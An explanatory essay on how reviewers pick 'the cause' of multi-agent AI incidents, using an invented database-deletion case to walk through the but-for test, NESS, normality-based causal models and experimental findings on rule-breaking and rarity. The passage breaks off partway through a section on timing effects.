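# Causal selection bias in human reviews of multi-agent AI incidents

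## What it means to name the cause of an incident

Causal selection means singling out one of several real contributors to an event as "the cause". People do this in everyday talk about accidents, and investigators do it formally when they close a case. Psychologists have found since the 1980s that people tend to choose whatever was unusual, broke a rule, or is easiest to imagine happening differently. This tendency matters for incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software with little supervision, because such incidents rarely have a single contributor. The agent acts, but people inside the organisation chose its task and permissions, and outside firms supply the services it runs on. The facts alone may not determine which of these a reviewer should name as the cause.

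An invented incident illustrates the difficulty. A software company uses an AI agent to delete test databases it no longer needs. The agent mistakes a live database for a test copy and issues a command that deletes it, along with a customer's records. The command works because an engineer gave the agent an access key to all of the company's storage some months earlier, although the job required access only to the test area. The loss is permanent because the cloud vendor, a third party (a person or firm outside the organisation running the AI), keeps the backup on the same storage as the original, so the command erases both.

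### The but-for test

Lawyers check whether something contributed to a harm by asking whether the harm would still have happened without it. This is the but-for test, by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Without the delete command, the database would still be there. Without the broad access, the storage system would have rejected the command. Without the shared storage, the company would have lost the original but restored the customer's records from the backup. All three are therefore contributing factors, meaning acts, omissions or conditions that helped bring the harm about, whether or not anyone calls them the cause.

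Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, use a notation that makes the tie visible. They model a forest fire in wood so wet that it takes both a lightning strike and a dropped match to start it. Write 1 for a factor that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and the data loss has the same form:

loss = min(command, access, shared storage)

The minimum is 1 only if all three terms are 1, so setting any one of them to 0 prevents the loss. Philosophers and psychologists call this structure conjunctive because the harm needed all the factors together. The three terms are interchangeable in the equation, so the but-for test alone gives a reviewer no reason to pick the agent over the engineer or the vendor.

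More than three factors pass the test. Bebb and Beebee point out in *Causal selection and egalitarianism* that the sending of an email depends on its author pressing "send", but also on the electricity supply, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. The data loss likewise depended on the customer having signed up with the company. Each answer also depends on how well the reviewer knows what would have happened otherwise. If the agent had been refused access, it might have found and used another key on the company's systems. In that case the narrower access would not have saved the data, and the engineer's act would fail the test.

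With redundancy the test goes wrong in the opposite direction and clears factors that plainly contributed. Suppose the company runs two clean-up agents with the same access key, and both issue the delete command at the same moment. Without the first agent's command, the second agent's command would have destroyed the data anyway, and the reverse holds too:

loss = min(max(command 1, command 2), access, shared storage)

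The two commands are now disjunctive causes, meaning that either would have been enough to cause the loss. Neither passes the but-for test, while the engineer's grant of access and the vendor's storage arrangement still do. A reviewer who applied the test mechanically would report that an engineer and a vendor lost the data and that no agent's command contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) gives the standard legal example of two huntsmen who independently shoot and kill the same person at the same time.

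One repair replaces "necessary for the harm" with "a necessary element of a sufficient set", which lawyers shorten to NESS. The first command, the broad access and the shared storage are together sufficient for the loss. Without the command, the other two would not be sufficient, so the command counts as a cause. The second agent's command counts for the same reason. Critics reply that NESS relies on dependable generalisations about what follows from what, and that few of these exist outside simple physical processes. A storage system behaves predictably enough for the method, but it is much harder to establish whether a differently worded instruction would have stopped the agent.

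A reviewer needs the timestamps as well as the equation. If the first command had emptied the storage a minute before the second arrived, only the first would be a cause, yet neither would pass the but-for test. Courts decide such cases without a perfect test. They hold both people liable when each was culpable and did enough to cause the harm alone. If one act prevented the other from taking effect, they hold only the person whose act took effect liable. Courts are more lenient about omissions, and mostly hold neither person liable when both neglected a duty and either neglect would have been enough to cause the harm.

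### Causes and mere conditions

A factor is a cause if it stands in the right relation to the harm, and several factors can do so at once. One of them becomes "the cause" when a person picks it out. John Stuart Mill doubted that this choice had any rational basis. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), he defined the cause as "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together". When someone eats a dish and dies, people say that the dish was the cause, though the death also required a particular constitution and state of health. When a man slips on a ladder and is killed, nobody mentions his weight, though it was also a condition of his death. Mill wrote of the "capricious manner" in which people choose, and thought that they could call nearly any condition the cause if it suited their purpose.

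Mill noticed that people tend to name as the cause the event that completes the set of conditions, rather than the states that already existed, although that event "has really no closer relation to the effect" than the other conditions. In the data loss, the delete command is such an event. The access key and the shared storage had been in place for months, and on Mill's account people would be less likely to name them as the cause for that reason alone.

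The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought people choose causes more systematically than Mill allowed. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) explains their view that people reserve "the cause" for departures from the normal course of events and for free, deliberate human actions. That is why an ordinary person asked about a fire names the short circuit or the dropped cigarette and leaves out the oxygen. What is normal depends on the setting. In a laboratory that takes care to exclude oxygen, its presence may well be the cause of a fire. Hart and Honoré also counted an omission as a cause when something that normally prevents harm has failed.

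Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people use words, and other legal scholars have dismissed judges' appeals to common sense as "an empty slogan". Summers argues that later experiments support both principles as descriptions of ordinary judgement. The principles are harder to apply to the data loss. Power to the data centre is a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. Any of the three contributors could be the cause, like the cigarette, since each was unusual in some respect and nobody intended the loss. Whether people treat an AI agent's command as anything like a free and deliberate action is an empirical question.

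Bebb and Beebee describe two positions on whether selection gets anything right about causation itself. Egalitarians hold that everything the harm depended on is equally a cause, and that selection only picks out some of these causes and "deselects" the rest. On the rival position, the ordinary concept of causation is itself selective, so a factor that people decline to call a cause is not a cause in the ordinary sense. The experiments do not yet decide between the two, partly because a participant who disagrees that "the vendor caused the loss" may mean only that the vendor is not worth mentioning.

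*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) defends causal selection on practical grounds, arguing that naming a cause directs attention to the factor people should change. A student who failed a test would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for her to reflect that she would have passed if she had drunk less the night before. This is a serious argument for letting incident reviewers name a cause. However, Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish their proposal from finding whoever could have avoided the harm most easily, so the cause a reviewer selects may not be the best thing to change. After the data loss, the best repair might be to add a confirmation step before any deletion, even though no one broke a rule or did anything unusual by leaving that step out.

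### Three kinds of norm

"Normal" covers several standards, and the data loss involved a departure from each. A statistical norm is a standard of what usually happens. If the agent had finished several hundred clean-up jobs without touching a live database, its command that afternoon was statistically rare. A prescriptive norm is a standard of what ought to be done, whether it comes from morality, law or an institution's policy. If company policy restricts each agent to the storage its task requires, the engineer broke a prescriptive norm. A functional norm is a standard of how a device should work. A backup is supposed to survive the loss of the original, and the vendor's could not. Halpern and Hitchcock note, using car engines as their example, that a device that malfunctions falls short of a standard even though it has done no moral wrong.

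An act can meet one standard and fail another. If most engineers at the company hand out broad keys, this engineer did something both usual and forbidden. Whether an act is statistically normal also depends on what the reviewer compares it with. The deletion may be rare for this agent but fairly common among agents of its type. Hitchcock and Knobe think people combine these judgments into one overall impression of how normal an event was.

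Reviewers can therefore agree on every fact and still name different causes. Halpern and Hitchcock attribute this disagreement to different rankings of what is normal. An analyst who tracks error rates may name the agent, a compliance officer the engineer, and a storage specialist the vendor, even though all three accept the same equation for the loss. Formal models quantify this process, and experiments test how strongly each kind of norm affects which cause people name.

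### What investigators write, and who uses it

Official investigators have to select among causes. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. One case illustrates the format of a finding, though it can't establish a pattern. A tug driver kept pushing a regional jet after the wing walker had signalled to stop, and the jet's tail struck another aircraft. The NTSB gave as the probable cause the two workers' lack of communication and the driver's failure to watch the wing walker. It listed nearby lightning, which had kept the crew from wearing headsets, as a contributing factor. With headsets on, the two might well have avoided the collision, so the lightning arguably passes the but-for test as well.

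The international aviation rules do little to separate causes from contributing factors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that "led to" an accident. It defines contributing factors as those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. All three contributors to the data loss fit both definitions. Software companies usually publish a postmortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the planned fixes. They often name a "root cause" in it, meaning an underlying factor whose repair should prevent a recurrence. The nearest equivalent in aviation is a recommendation from an ICAO meeting that the list of causes include "both the immediate and the deeper systemic causes".

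Some aviation bodies would drop the word "cause" from investigation reports. *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, argues that the paragraph headed "causes" is often the only one the media read, and that it reduces a complex event to a few avoidable errors. It lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay as countries whose investigators avoid the term. The manufacturers' council ICCAIA has warned that "cause" may suggest culprits to judicial authorities. Pilots and manufacturers have an interest in the change because such a paragraph is likely to name them, but that does not make their account of how people read reports wrong.

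The choice of cause affects what gets fixed. The NTSB, for example, issues safety recommendations alongside its finding of probable cause. After the data loss, a company that blames the agent will probably change the model or its instructions, while one that blames the engineer will tighten the engineer's permissions. Blaming the vendor leads to separate backups, which would also protect the data from a fire or a careless employee.

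Naming a cause also matters for liability. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) call selecting a cause a critical first step towards establishing liability. They write that the many parties in an AI supply chain make this step harder. US law keeps the NTSB's final reports out of civil lawsuits, as the aviation consultancy AeroVerdict explains, but that protection does not extend to a company's own postmortem.

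When statistics rely on a rule for selecting causes, readers can mistake the result of that rule for a fact about the world. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, investigated a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes and recorded a "critical reason" for each, defined as the last event in the causal chain. Its fact sheet *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* assigns that reason to the driver in 94 percent of crashes and to a vehicle component in about 2 percent. NHTSA warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Its own website nevertheless attributed 94 percent of serious crashes to human error while promoting automated vehicles, as Visual Expert documents, and Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) names the then transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, as a prominent user of the figure. A database of AI incidents that used the same rule would list the data loss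 under agent error, because the agent's command came last, while one that recorded the most recent breach of policy would list it under human error.

### Three tests of a reliable report

A report can therefore mislead the people who act on it even if every line is accurate. Three tests help determine whether they can rely on the cause it names.

The most familiar test is agreement, meaning that other competent reviewers, working separately from the same evidence, would name the same cause. If the analyst, the compliance officer and the storage specialist would each name a different one, the published answer depends on who reviewed the incident. But agreement alone is weak evidence, because reviewers with the same training or employer may tend to select the same kinds of causes.

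A second test is whether the named cause stays the same when irrelevant parts of the account change. A reviewer should not shift the cause from the agent to the vendor because the writer described the vendor first or gave the agent a human name. Which changes are irrelevant depends on the reviewer's purpose. Whether company policy forbade the broad key does not affect whether the key contributed to the loss, but it may properly affect how the company deals with its engineers.

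Completeness means keeping the other contributors on record. If a postmortem names the agent's command as the cause but also describes the access key and the shared storage, a later reader can choose a different cause. The NTSB's format allows this in principle, but if the pilots' federation is right about reading habits, many readers don't read past the first heading.

A selective report fails differently from a false one. If the postmortem blames a disk fault, or claims that the vendor kept the backup on separate storage, it is false, and checking the logs would show this. Suppose instead that it states only that the agent deleted the customer's data. That is true, but it omits the engineer's key and the vendor's storage arrangement, and both may still be in place when the next agent starts work. Mill called such a statement "incomplete". It becomes false once the writer adds that the agent's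 command was the only cause, or that the vendor's arrangement made no difference.

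## Formal models of why one cause stands out

The equation for the data loss treats its three contributors alike, so something else must explain why a reviewer singles one out. Several philosophers and psychologists propose that people judge whether something caused a harm by imagining how events might have gone differently, and that some alternatives come to mind more readily than others. Formal models use this idea to give each contributor a score.

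### Imagining a return to normal

*Cause and Norm* combines the claims that norms influence which alternatives people consider relevant and that people's causal intuitions depend on the alternatives they consider. Halpern and Hitchcock add the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's 1986 observation that when people mentally undo an event, they tend to change something exceptional that led up to it rather than something routine. Someone thinking about the data loss can easily picture the agent leaving the live database alone, as it had on every earlier job. Picturing the vendor storing backups in a way it never has is harder.

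Halpern and Hitchcock build this asymmetry into a definition of causation that allows for degrees. They call each complete combination of facts a "world" and rank worlds by how normal they are. A "witness" for a factor is a world in which changing that factor prevents the harm, and a factor counts as a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as the actual world. The best cause is the one with the most normal witness, and they think people usually mean this one when they say "the cause".

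Suppose that mistaken deletions are rare, while broad keys and shared storage are customary. A world without the delete command is then more normal than what happened, so the command counts as a cause. A world with a narrow key departs from custom, so it does not qualify as a witness. The engineer's act is therefore not a cause at all under this definition, although it passes the but-for test.

If a policy forbids broad keys and the reviewer gives it more weight than the custom, both the command and the key qualify as causes. But a world without the command still contains the forbidden key, and a world with a narrow key still contains the mistaken command. Halpern and Hitchcock's rough rule does not rank two worlds when each is more typical than the other in some respect, unless there is a special reason to do so. The definition can therefore fail to identify a single best cause, which seems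 right here.

The ranking of worlds has no effect on the equation. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the equation as objective, but think people can defend or criticise the ranking "on rational grounds". A reviewer who names the engineer as the cause should therefore be able to state which norm that choice relies on.

### Strength as necessity and sufficiency

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, replace the ranking with numbers. They describe a simple procedure that people might follow, repeated many times:

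1. Imagine the factor as either present or absent. The more normal its presence is, the more often it is imagined as present.
2. If it is absent, keep everything else as it actually was and check whether the harm disappears. This tests necessity.
3. If it is present, let the other conditions vary as they normally would and check whether the harm follows. This tests sufficiency.

The factor's strength is the share of rounds in which the check succeeds. Over many rounds it settles at

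strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

where p is the factor's normality, a number between 0 and 1. People mostly imagine a rare or forbidden factor as absent, so its score depends mainly on whether it was necessary. They mostly imagine a commonplace factor as present, so its score depends mainly on whether it would have been enough.

Steps 2 and 3 treat the surrounding circumstances differently because Icard and colleagues think a factor needs to have been necessary only in the actual circumstances, but to seem fully causal, it should also have been enough to produce the outcome under slightly different conditions. A match that would start a fire only in one rare combination of wind and humidity seems a weaker cause than one that would start a fire on most days.

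When a harm needed two factors, with normalities p and q, the first has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of q, so its strength is 1 − p + pq. Strength falls as p rises, so a factor scores higher when it is abnormal (abnormal inflation). Strength rises with q, so a factor scores lower when the other one is abnormal (causal supersession). Experiments had already found both effects, and had found no supersession when either factor alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Icard and colleagues found no earlier measure of causal strength that reproduced more than two of these three patterns.

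The formula covers only two factors. If the three factors in the data loss vary independently, the natural extension is to calculate each factor's sufficiency by multiplying the normality of the other two. Suppose a reviewer judges normality by what usually happens and assigns 0.1 to the delete command, 0.8 to the broad access and 0.9 to the vendor's shared storage. These values are invented, but their ordering is plausible for an agent that rarely errs at a company where broad keys are common.

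- Delete command: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.972
- Broad access: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.272
- Shared storage: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.172

The last term is always the product of all three values, 0.072, so each score is 1 − p + 0.072. Whenever a harm needed all its factors together, the formula ranks them from least to most normal.

Now suppose a company policy against broad keys lowers the normality of the engineer's act from 0.8 to 0.2. Icard and colleagues do not specify how people combine statistical and prescriptive norms when judging normality, so the size of this drop is also invented. The product of the three values falls to 0.018, and the scores become 0.918 for the command, 0.818 for the access and 0.118 for the storage.

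The key opens the same storage as before, and the loss still needed all three factors. But the engineer's score has tripled, and the agent's has fallen even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent. The command still ranks first, but only by 0.1. A stricter reviewer who set the forbidden key at 0.05 would put the engineer first, by 0.955 to 0.905. So two reviewers could name different causes just because they disagree about how seriously to take a policy.

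### When either agent would have been enough

The ranking reverses in the version of the incident with two clean-up agents. Hold the access and the storage fixed. Neither command was then necessary, and each was sufficient. The formula reduces to

strength = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p

If the first agent deletes live data with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.6, their causal strengths are also 0.1 and 0.6, so the more normal agent scores higher. Icard and colleagues used the formula to predict this effect, called abnormal deflation, and then found it in two experiments, one on broken rules and one on rare events.

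This result is evidence against a rival explanation, that people call rule-breakers causes because they blame them. Blame should raise a rule-breaker's causal rating whatever the causal structure, but in these experiments the rating fell when the other person's act would have been enough to produce the outcome. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may still play some part, and suspect that a similar motive made participants reluctant to credit a rule-breaker with a good outcome.

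A reviewer who gets the structure wrong will therefore get the ranking backwards. Suppose the reviewer mistakenly believes that the storage system deletes a database only after two separate requests. The agent that rarely errs would then score 0.96 and the other agent 0.46, so the reviewer would name the first as the cause.

The formula also fails in at least one simple case. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* discusses an experiment in which a ball would pass through a gate only if two other balls both reached it, and barriers stopped both. The most natural application of the formula favours the ball that the barrier usually stops, but participants chose each ball about half the time. Incident reviews often concern something that failed to happen, such as an alert that needed both a working log and an engineer on call when the company had neither. The formula may not predict well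 what people would say about such a case.

### Strength as correlation

In *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, Quillien and Lucas also assume that people imagine many versions of an event, but they replace the separate tests of necessity and sufficiency with a single judgment of how closely the factor and the outcome vary together across those versions. In simple structures, where nothing influences both the factor and the outcome, this amounts to the ordinary statistical correlation between them.

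Their model also keeps imagination closer to what happened. For each factor, people copy its actual state with probability s and otherwise draw a state according to its prior probability. A factor that was actually present is therefore imagined as present with probability

s + (1 − s) × prior probability

Quillien and Lucas took this rule from earlier research on how people answer "what if" questions. In their own experiments, a value of 0.73 for s fitted best. At that value, a reviewer would imagine the agent issuing the delete command in about 76 percent of versions because the agent actually issued it, even though such commands are rare.

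The model uses probabilities, but Quillien and Lucas suggest that moral norms affect causal judgments in a similar way, by making some alternatives easier to imagine. The following scores use the same normality values in place of probabilities.

| Contributor | Necessity and sufficiency, no policy | Necessity and sufficiency, with policy | Correlation, no policy | Correlation, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
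| Delete command | 0.972 | 0.918 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Broad access | 0.272 | 0.818 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Shared storage | 0.172 | 0.118 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The two models can be compared only on the order and the direction of change, and they match on both. The correlation model also ranks the more normal of the two redundant agents higher, by 0.47 to 0.29. For a simple incident, it therefore makes little difference which model is right.

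Both models score factors one at a time. *Plural Causes* proposes that people can also select a pair of factors as the cause, as when someone blames a stomachache on the cake and the pie together. In the correlation model, the command and the broad access treated as a single factor score 0.95 without the policy, higher than the command alone. But all three factors together score exactly 1, so the complete list would always be selected if correlation were the only criterion. If people name only one or two factors, something other than correlation must limit them, perhaps the effort of saying more.

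### Where the predictions part

Even when two agents are redundant, the models disagree about whether one agent's score depends on how normal the other's command was, though they agree on which agent ranks higher. The score does not depend on this in the formula of Icard and colleagues, but in the correlation model it rises as the other agent's command becomes less normal. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) varied the probabilities of both events in small steps and found patterns that existing theories did not describe well. Quillien and Lucas reanalysed the data and found that, when either event would have been enough to cause the outcome, participants gave the highest ratings to a likely event whose alternative was unlikely, as the correlation model predicts.

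The models' predictions differ more sharply when a harm needed some of its contributors but not all. Suppose a deletion goes ahead if at least two of three automated checks approve it, and all three wrongly approve this one. One check almost never approves a bad request, another approves half of them, and the last approves nearly all. No single approval was necessary, so the most lenient check is the main cause under the formula of Icard and colleagues. Under the correlation model, the main cause is the middle check, because in many of the imagined versions the strict check refuses and the lenient one approves, which leaves the outcome dependent on the middle one.

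Quillien and Lucas tested the same structure with a game of chance. A player drew one ball from each of three urns, in which 1, 10 and 19 of the 20 balls were coloured, and needed two coloured balls to win. All three balls drawn were coloured. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the player had won because of each draw. The average rating was 6.52 for the draw from the urn with 10 coloured balls, 5.52 for the urn with 1 and 5.12 for the urn with 19.

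In a second version, the player missed at the easiest urn and won with the other two draws. The rules and probabilities were the same, but participants now rated the rarest success highest, at 7.65 against 6.36 for the middle urn. This supports the assumption that people imagine alternatives close to what happened. The model fitted the ratings poorly when s was set to zero, which would mean that people ignore what happened and imagine events only according to their prior probability.

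The correlation model's predictions correlated with the average ratings in these two versions at 0.99, and the older model's at 0.67. That comparison uses only five averages, but the correlation model also fitted the individual ratings better. In a pinball-like game with 357 participants, the correlation model's predictions again correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.91, against 0.81 for the older model). Participants' ratings in that game depended slightly on the usual position of a flipper that the ball never reached, an effect that the older model could not produce. In another urn game, the older model fitted the averages better (0.98, against 0.80 for the correlation model), while the two fitted the individual ratings almost equally well.

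The correlation model therefore has the better record, especially where several combinations of factors could have produced the outcome. However, Quillien and Lucas tested only one way of measuring necessity and sufficiency, and Icard and colleagues had left the general definitions open. Woodward offers a simpler account of the three-urn results. People might first pick the most probable winning pair, the middle and easiest urns, and then choose the less probable member of that pair. After a miss at the easiest urn, only one winning pair remains, and people would choose the rarer draw in it. This account needs no parameter s, but it gives no obvious role to the flipper that the ball never reached.

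All these games had exact rules and probabilities that participants could learn. An incident reviewer usually has to guess how often an agent makes a given mistake, and may not know which combinations of failures would have been enough to cause the incident. The experiments show how people choose among causes once they know how the system works, but in a real investigation, finding out how it works may be harder than choosing a cause.

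### The argument that selection is useful

A regular pattern in people's judgments may be a bias, but it may also serve a purpose. *Cause and Norm* defends the pattern on the grounds that naming a cause shows people what to change, and Woodward takes up this defence. Someone who wants to start a fire in a forest full of dry leaves should bring a match, since the leaves will be there anyway. The rare factor is the one worth supplying, and people also call it the cause. The same reasoning applies to broken rules, where the obvious remedy is to get the rule-breaker to comply.

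Incident reviewers, however, want to prevent harm. If a fire needs both a match and dry leaves, removing either prevents it. Woodward accepts that someone who cares only about prevention, and considers only how common the factors are, should be indifferent between them. Defenders reply that changing the rare factor is better for producing an outcome and no worse for preventing it. That may justify a general habit of focusing on rare factors, but it gives the software company no reason to work on its agent rather than its access keys.

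*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) develops a version of the defence based on conversation. It measures an explanation by how much it improves the listener's later decisions, compared with hearing no explanation. The speaker often does not know what those decisions will be, but can imagine that the listener is playing a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores if that would change the outcome. Harding and colleagues show that a helpful speaker would cite the abnormal factor when the outcome needed both factors and the normal one when either was enough, which matches what people do.

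Reading the normality values for the data loss as frequencies gives each cause a score in the game. Changing the command makes a difference whenever the access is broad and the storage is shared, so the command scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The access scores 0.09 and the storage 0.08, so on this measure the speaker should name the command.

But the game awards points for causing a loss as well as for preventing one:

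| Factor changed | Removing it prevents a loss | Adding it brings about a loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete command | 0.072 | 0.648 | 0.72 |
| Broad access | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| Shared storage | 0.072 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The three factors are equally useful for preventing losses. The command's entire advantage comes from situations in which no loss would have occurred but a mistaken command would cause one. A company about to let more agents delete databases can use this to judge how exposed its existing system is, but it is not evidence that repairing the agent would prevent more losses than narrowing the agent's access.

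The defence works much better when either of two factors would have been enough to cause the loss. If the two redundant agents issue mistaken commands with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.6, and the access and storage stay as they are, the chance of a loss is 0.64. Stopping the first agent lowers it only to 0.6, while stopping the second lowers it to 0.1. People tend to select the second agent as the cause, and it is the better one to fix. Choosing what to fix this way becomes doubtful if an agent's command is abnormal because it broke a rule, since this lowers the agent's score even though the company still has good reason to enforce the rule.

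Woodward also considers whether people are instead judging which of two possible causes was probably at work. A doctor who knows that either of two diseases could explain a symptom should suspect the more common one. This reasoning would be sensible when reviewing an incident with missing logs, but less so when the logs show that both agents issued the command, because reviewers then already know what each agent did.

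The communication-first account gives only limited support to naming a single cause in a postmortem. In one example, two roommates have both taken a third roommate's milk, and the best explanation includes both of them unless the longer answer takes too much effort to give. Adding a second sentence to a postmortem takes very little effort. In this account, the best explanation also depends on the listener, and a postmortem has many readers. The agent's developer can use the fact that the agent mistook a live database for a test copy, while the vendor's other customers need to know about the backups.

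Omitting a contributing cause may also mislead readers. Harding and colleagues describe a man who arrives late, finds his friend cross, and wonders whether the friend also minds a forgotten birthday. If the friend says only "because you were late", the man can infer that the birthday did not matter, since a helpful speaker would have mentioned it. A reader who learns only that the agent deleted the data may likewise infer that the vendor's storage made no difference.

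### The most abnormal factor and the best one to fix

Most calculations of the best intervention consider only how common each factor is. Woodward points out that ease of change should matter too, since lightning is rare but hard to control. An agent's occasional mistakes may be just as hard to control. The company could spend months retraining or re-instructing the agent and still not know whether it had removed the error, whereas an engineer could replace the broad key with a narrow one in an afternoon. Although the command scores 0.972 and the key only 0.272, the key is probably the better place to start.

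The most abnormal factor is a poor target for intervention when many things could trigger the harm. Woodward's example is a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. The formula of Icard and colleagues selects the infection, as a coroner probably would. Strengthening the patient's immune system would have been a better intervention, because it also protects against other infections. Woodward thinks causal selection often serves a purpose, but he concludes that the way people select causes in such cases may need to change.

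In the data loss, shared storage is the counterpart of malnutrition. Suppose four other things, such as a careless employee or a faulty script, could also delete the database, and each of the five triggers, including the agent's mistake, has a 0.1 chance of occurring over some period. If we ignore the access key and the storage stays shared, the chance of a permanent loss is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Fixing the agent perfectly lowers it to 34 percent. Separate backups would let the company recover from any of the five. Even when the formula includes the other four triggers, it gives the agent's command 0.99 and the shared storage 0.47.

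The selected cause is more likely to be the best thing to fix when the abnormal factor is a breach of a sound rule that the company can enforce. Narrowing the key would have saved the data whether or not a policy required it, so the rise in the key's score from 0.272 to 0.818 does not reflect greater protection. But the policy makes the fix easier to carry out, because the company has already decided that its engineers should use narrow keys.

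## Experiments on rule-breaking, rarity and imagined alternatives

Much of the experimental research on causal selection goes back to a story about pens, which Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave to participants in 2008. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite the receptionist's emailed reminders. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left. Participants agreed more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had, as Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) recount in *The good, the bad, and the timely*.

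The professor and the assistant each took one pen, and the shortage would not have happened unless both had. Professors in the story take pens as routinely as assistants do, so rarity can't explain why participants tended to call the professor the cause. The professor's rank might explain it, but Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) report in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* that participants were less inclined to call the professor the cause in a later version of the story, which lets everyone take pens. The rank is the same in both versions, so the rule itself makes a difference. Samland and colleagues also found the effect in five-year-olds, using a simplified version of the story, in *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge* (2016).

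### How one breach affects two ratings

Gill and colleagues had 1,000 American adults each read one of five stories about Sam and Brook. In one story, a library has two copies of a bestseller, and Sam and Brook take one each, leaving none for a third reader. Depending on the version, each of them either borrows the book properly or slips it into a bag because late fees bar them from borrowing. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Sam had caused the shortage. Across the five stories, breaking a rule raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points when Brook had followed the rules. This effect, abnormal inflation, is very large for a seven-point scale.

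Brook's conduct also affected Sam's rating, which fell by 0.88 points if Sam behaved properly and Brook did not. This effect is called causal supersession. An American court reasoned similarly in *Carter v. Towne* in 1870. A shopkeeper had sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could reach it. The court held that, because of their negligence, the sale did not count as the cause of the child's injuries.

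Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) begin *Causal superseding* with this case and test the idea in four experiments. In one with 60 participants, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends and Bill either buys or steals the right half. Participants rated how far Sue had caused the couple to own the pair. Her rating was 4.40 when Bill paid and 3.37 when he stole, though her purchase was identical. In a later experiment with 240 participants, Suzy and Billy walk into an office at the same moment and set off a motion detector. If the detector needed two people, Suzy's rating fell from 4.11 to 2.46 when Billy had orders to stay away. If one person was enough, Billy's disobedience made little difference to her rating (4.62 against 4.53).

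Rare events affect these judgments in the same way as broken rules. Another 120 people read about a player called Alex who won a game with a coin flip and a roll of two dice. When Alex needed both to win, participants rated the coin flip at 5.19 if almost any roll would have done, and at 2.88 if only a double six would. When either was enough to win, the difficulty of the roll did not matter. This suggests that a breach by the engineer could draw attention away from the vendor if the data loss required both the breach and the vendor's arrangement, as it did here. It should not if the vendor's arrangement alone would have destroyed the data.

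The ratings do not fit the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation among the contributors. In the stories about Sam and Brook, one person's breach raised that person's rating by 2.30 but lowered the other's by only 0.88. Gill and colleagues also ran a 3,000-person study on faulty devices and organs, such as a machine that buzzes only if two wires touch a battery. When one wire touched the battery although it was not supposed to, its rating rose by 0.98 points and that of the properly placed wire fell by 1.49.

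The two violations also interact. Sam's breach raised Sam's rating by 2.75 points when Brook had also broken a rule, compared with 2.30 when Brook had not. Supersession, the drop in Sam's rating when Brook broke a rule, shrank from 0.88 points to 0.43 when Sam had broken one too. The study of devices found the same pattern. These experiments did not test whether it holds when a reviewer discovers breaches one after another. If it does, the second offender's causal rating will rise sharply and the first offender's will fall only a little.

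Icard and colleagues' necessity and sufficiency formula predicted this interaction before anyone had looked for it. Correlation models predict it only under special conditions, so this result favours the older formula, although the correlation model did better in most of the games of chance. But Gill and colleagues found no interaction when they reanalysed Morris and colleagues' urn data. The interaction may arise only for broken rules and malfunctions, or only when people read a story.

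The evidence for abnormal deflation is more limited. Icard and colleagues found it in two experiments. Kominsky and colleagues also had stories that could have tested it, but they asked only about Suzy and the coin flip, not about the disobedient Billy or the lucky roll. A reviewer can therefore be more confident in inflation and supersession than in deflation.

Broken rules also tend to have a stronger effect than rarity. In stories that described frequencies in everyday words, Icard and colleagues found less than half as much inflation for rare events as for moral breaches. An engineer's breach of policy may therefore influence a reviewer more than an AI agent's uncharacteristic mistake.

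### Order, omissions and knowledge

Mill thought people tend to name the event that completes the set of conditions. Reuter and colleagues tested something close to this with 2,022 participants, 1,283 of whom answered a question about causes. In their scenario, Alice and Zoe work in different rooms and sometimes use the company's central computer. Nobody knows that the computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. When both logged in at 9:00, 81.5 percent of participants said both had caused the email. When one logged in at 9:00 and the other at 9:30, 39.5 percent chose both and 43.9 percent chose the later person alone.

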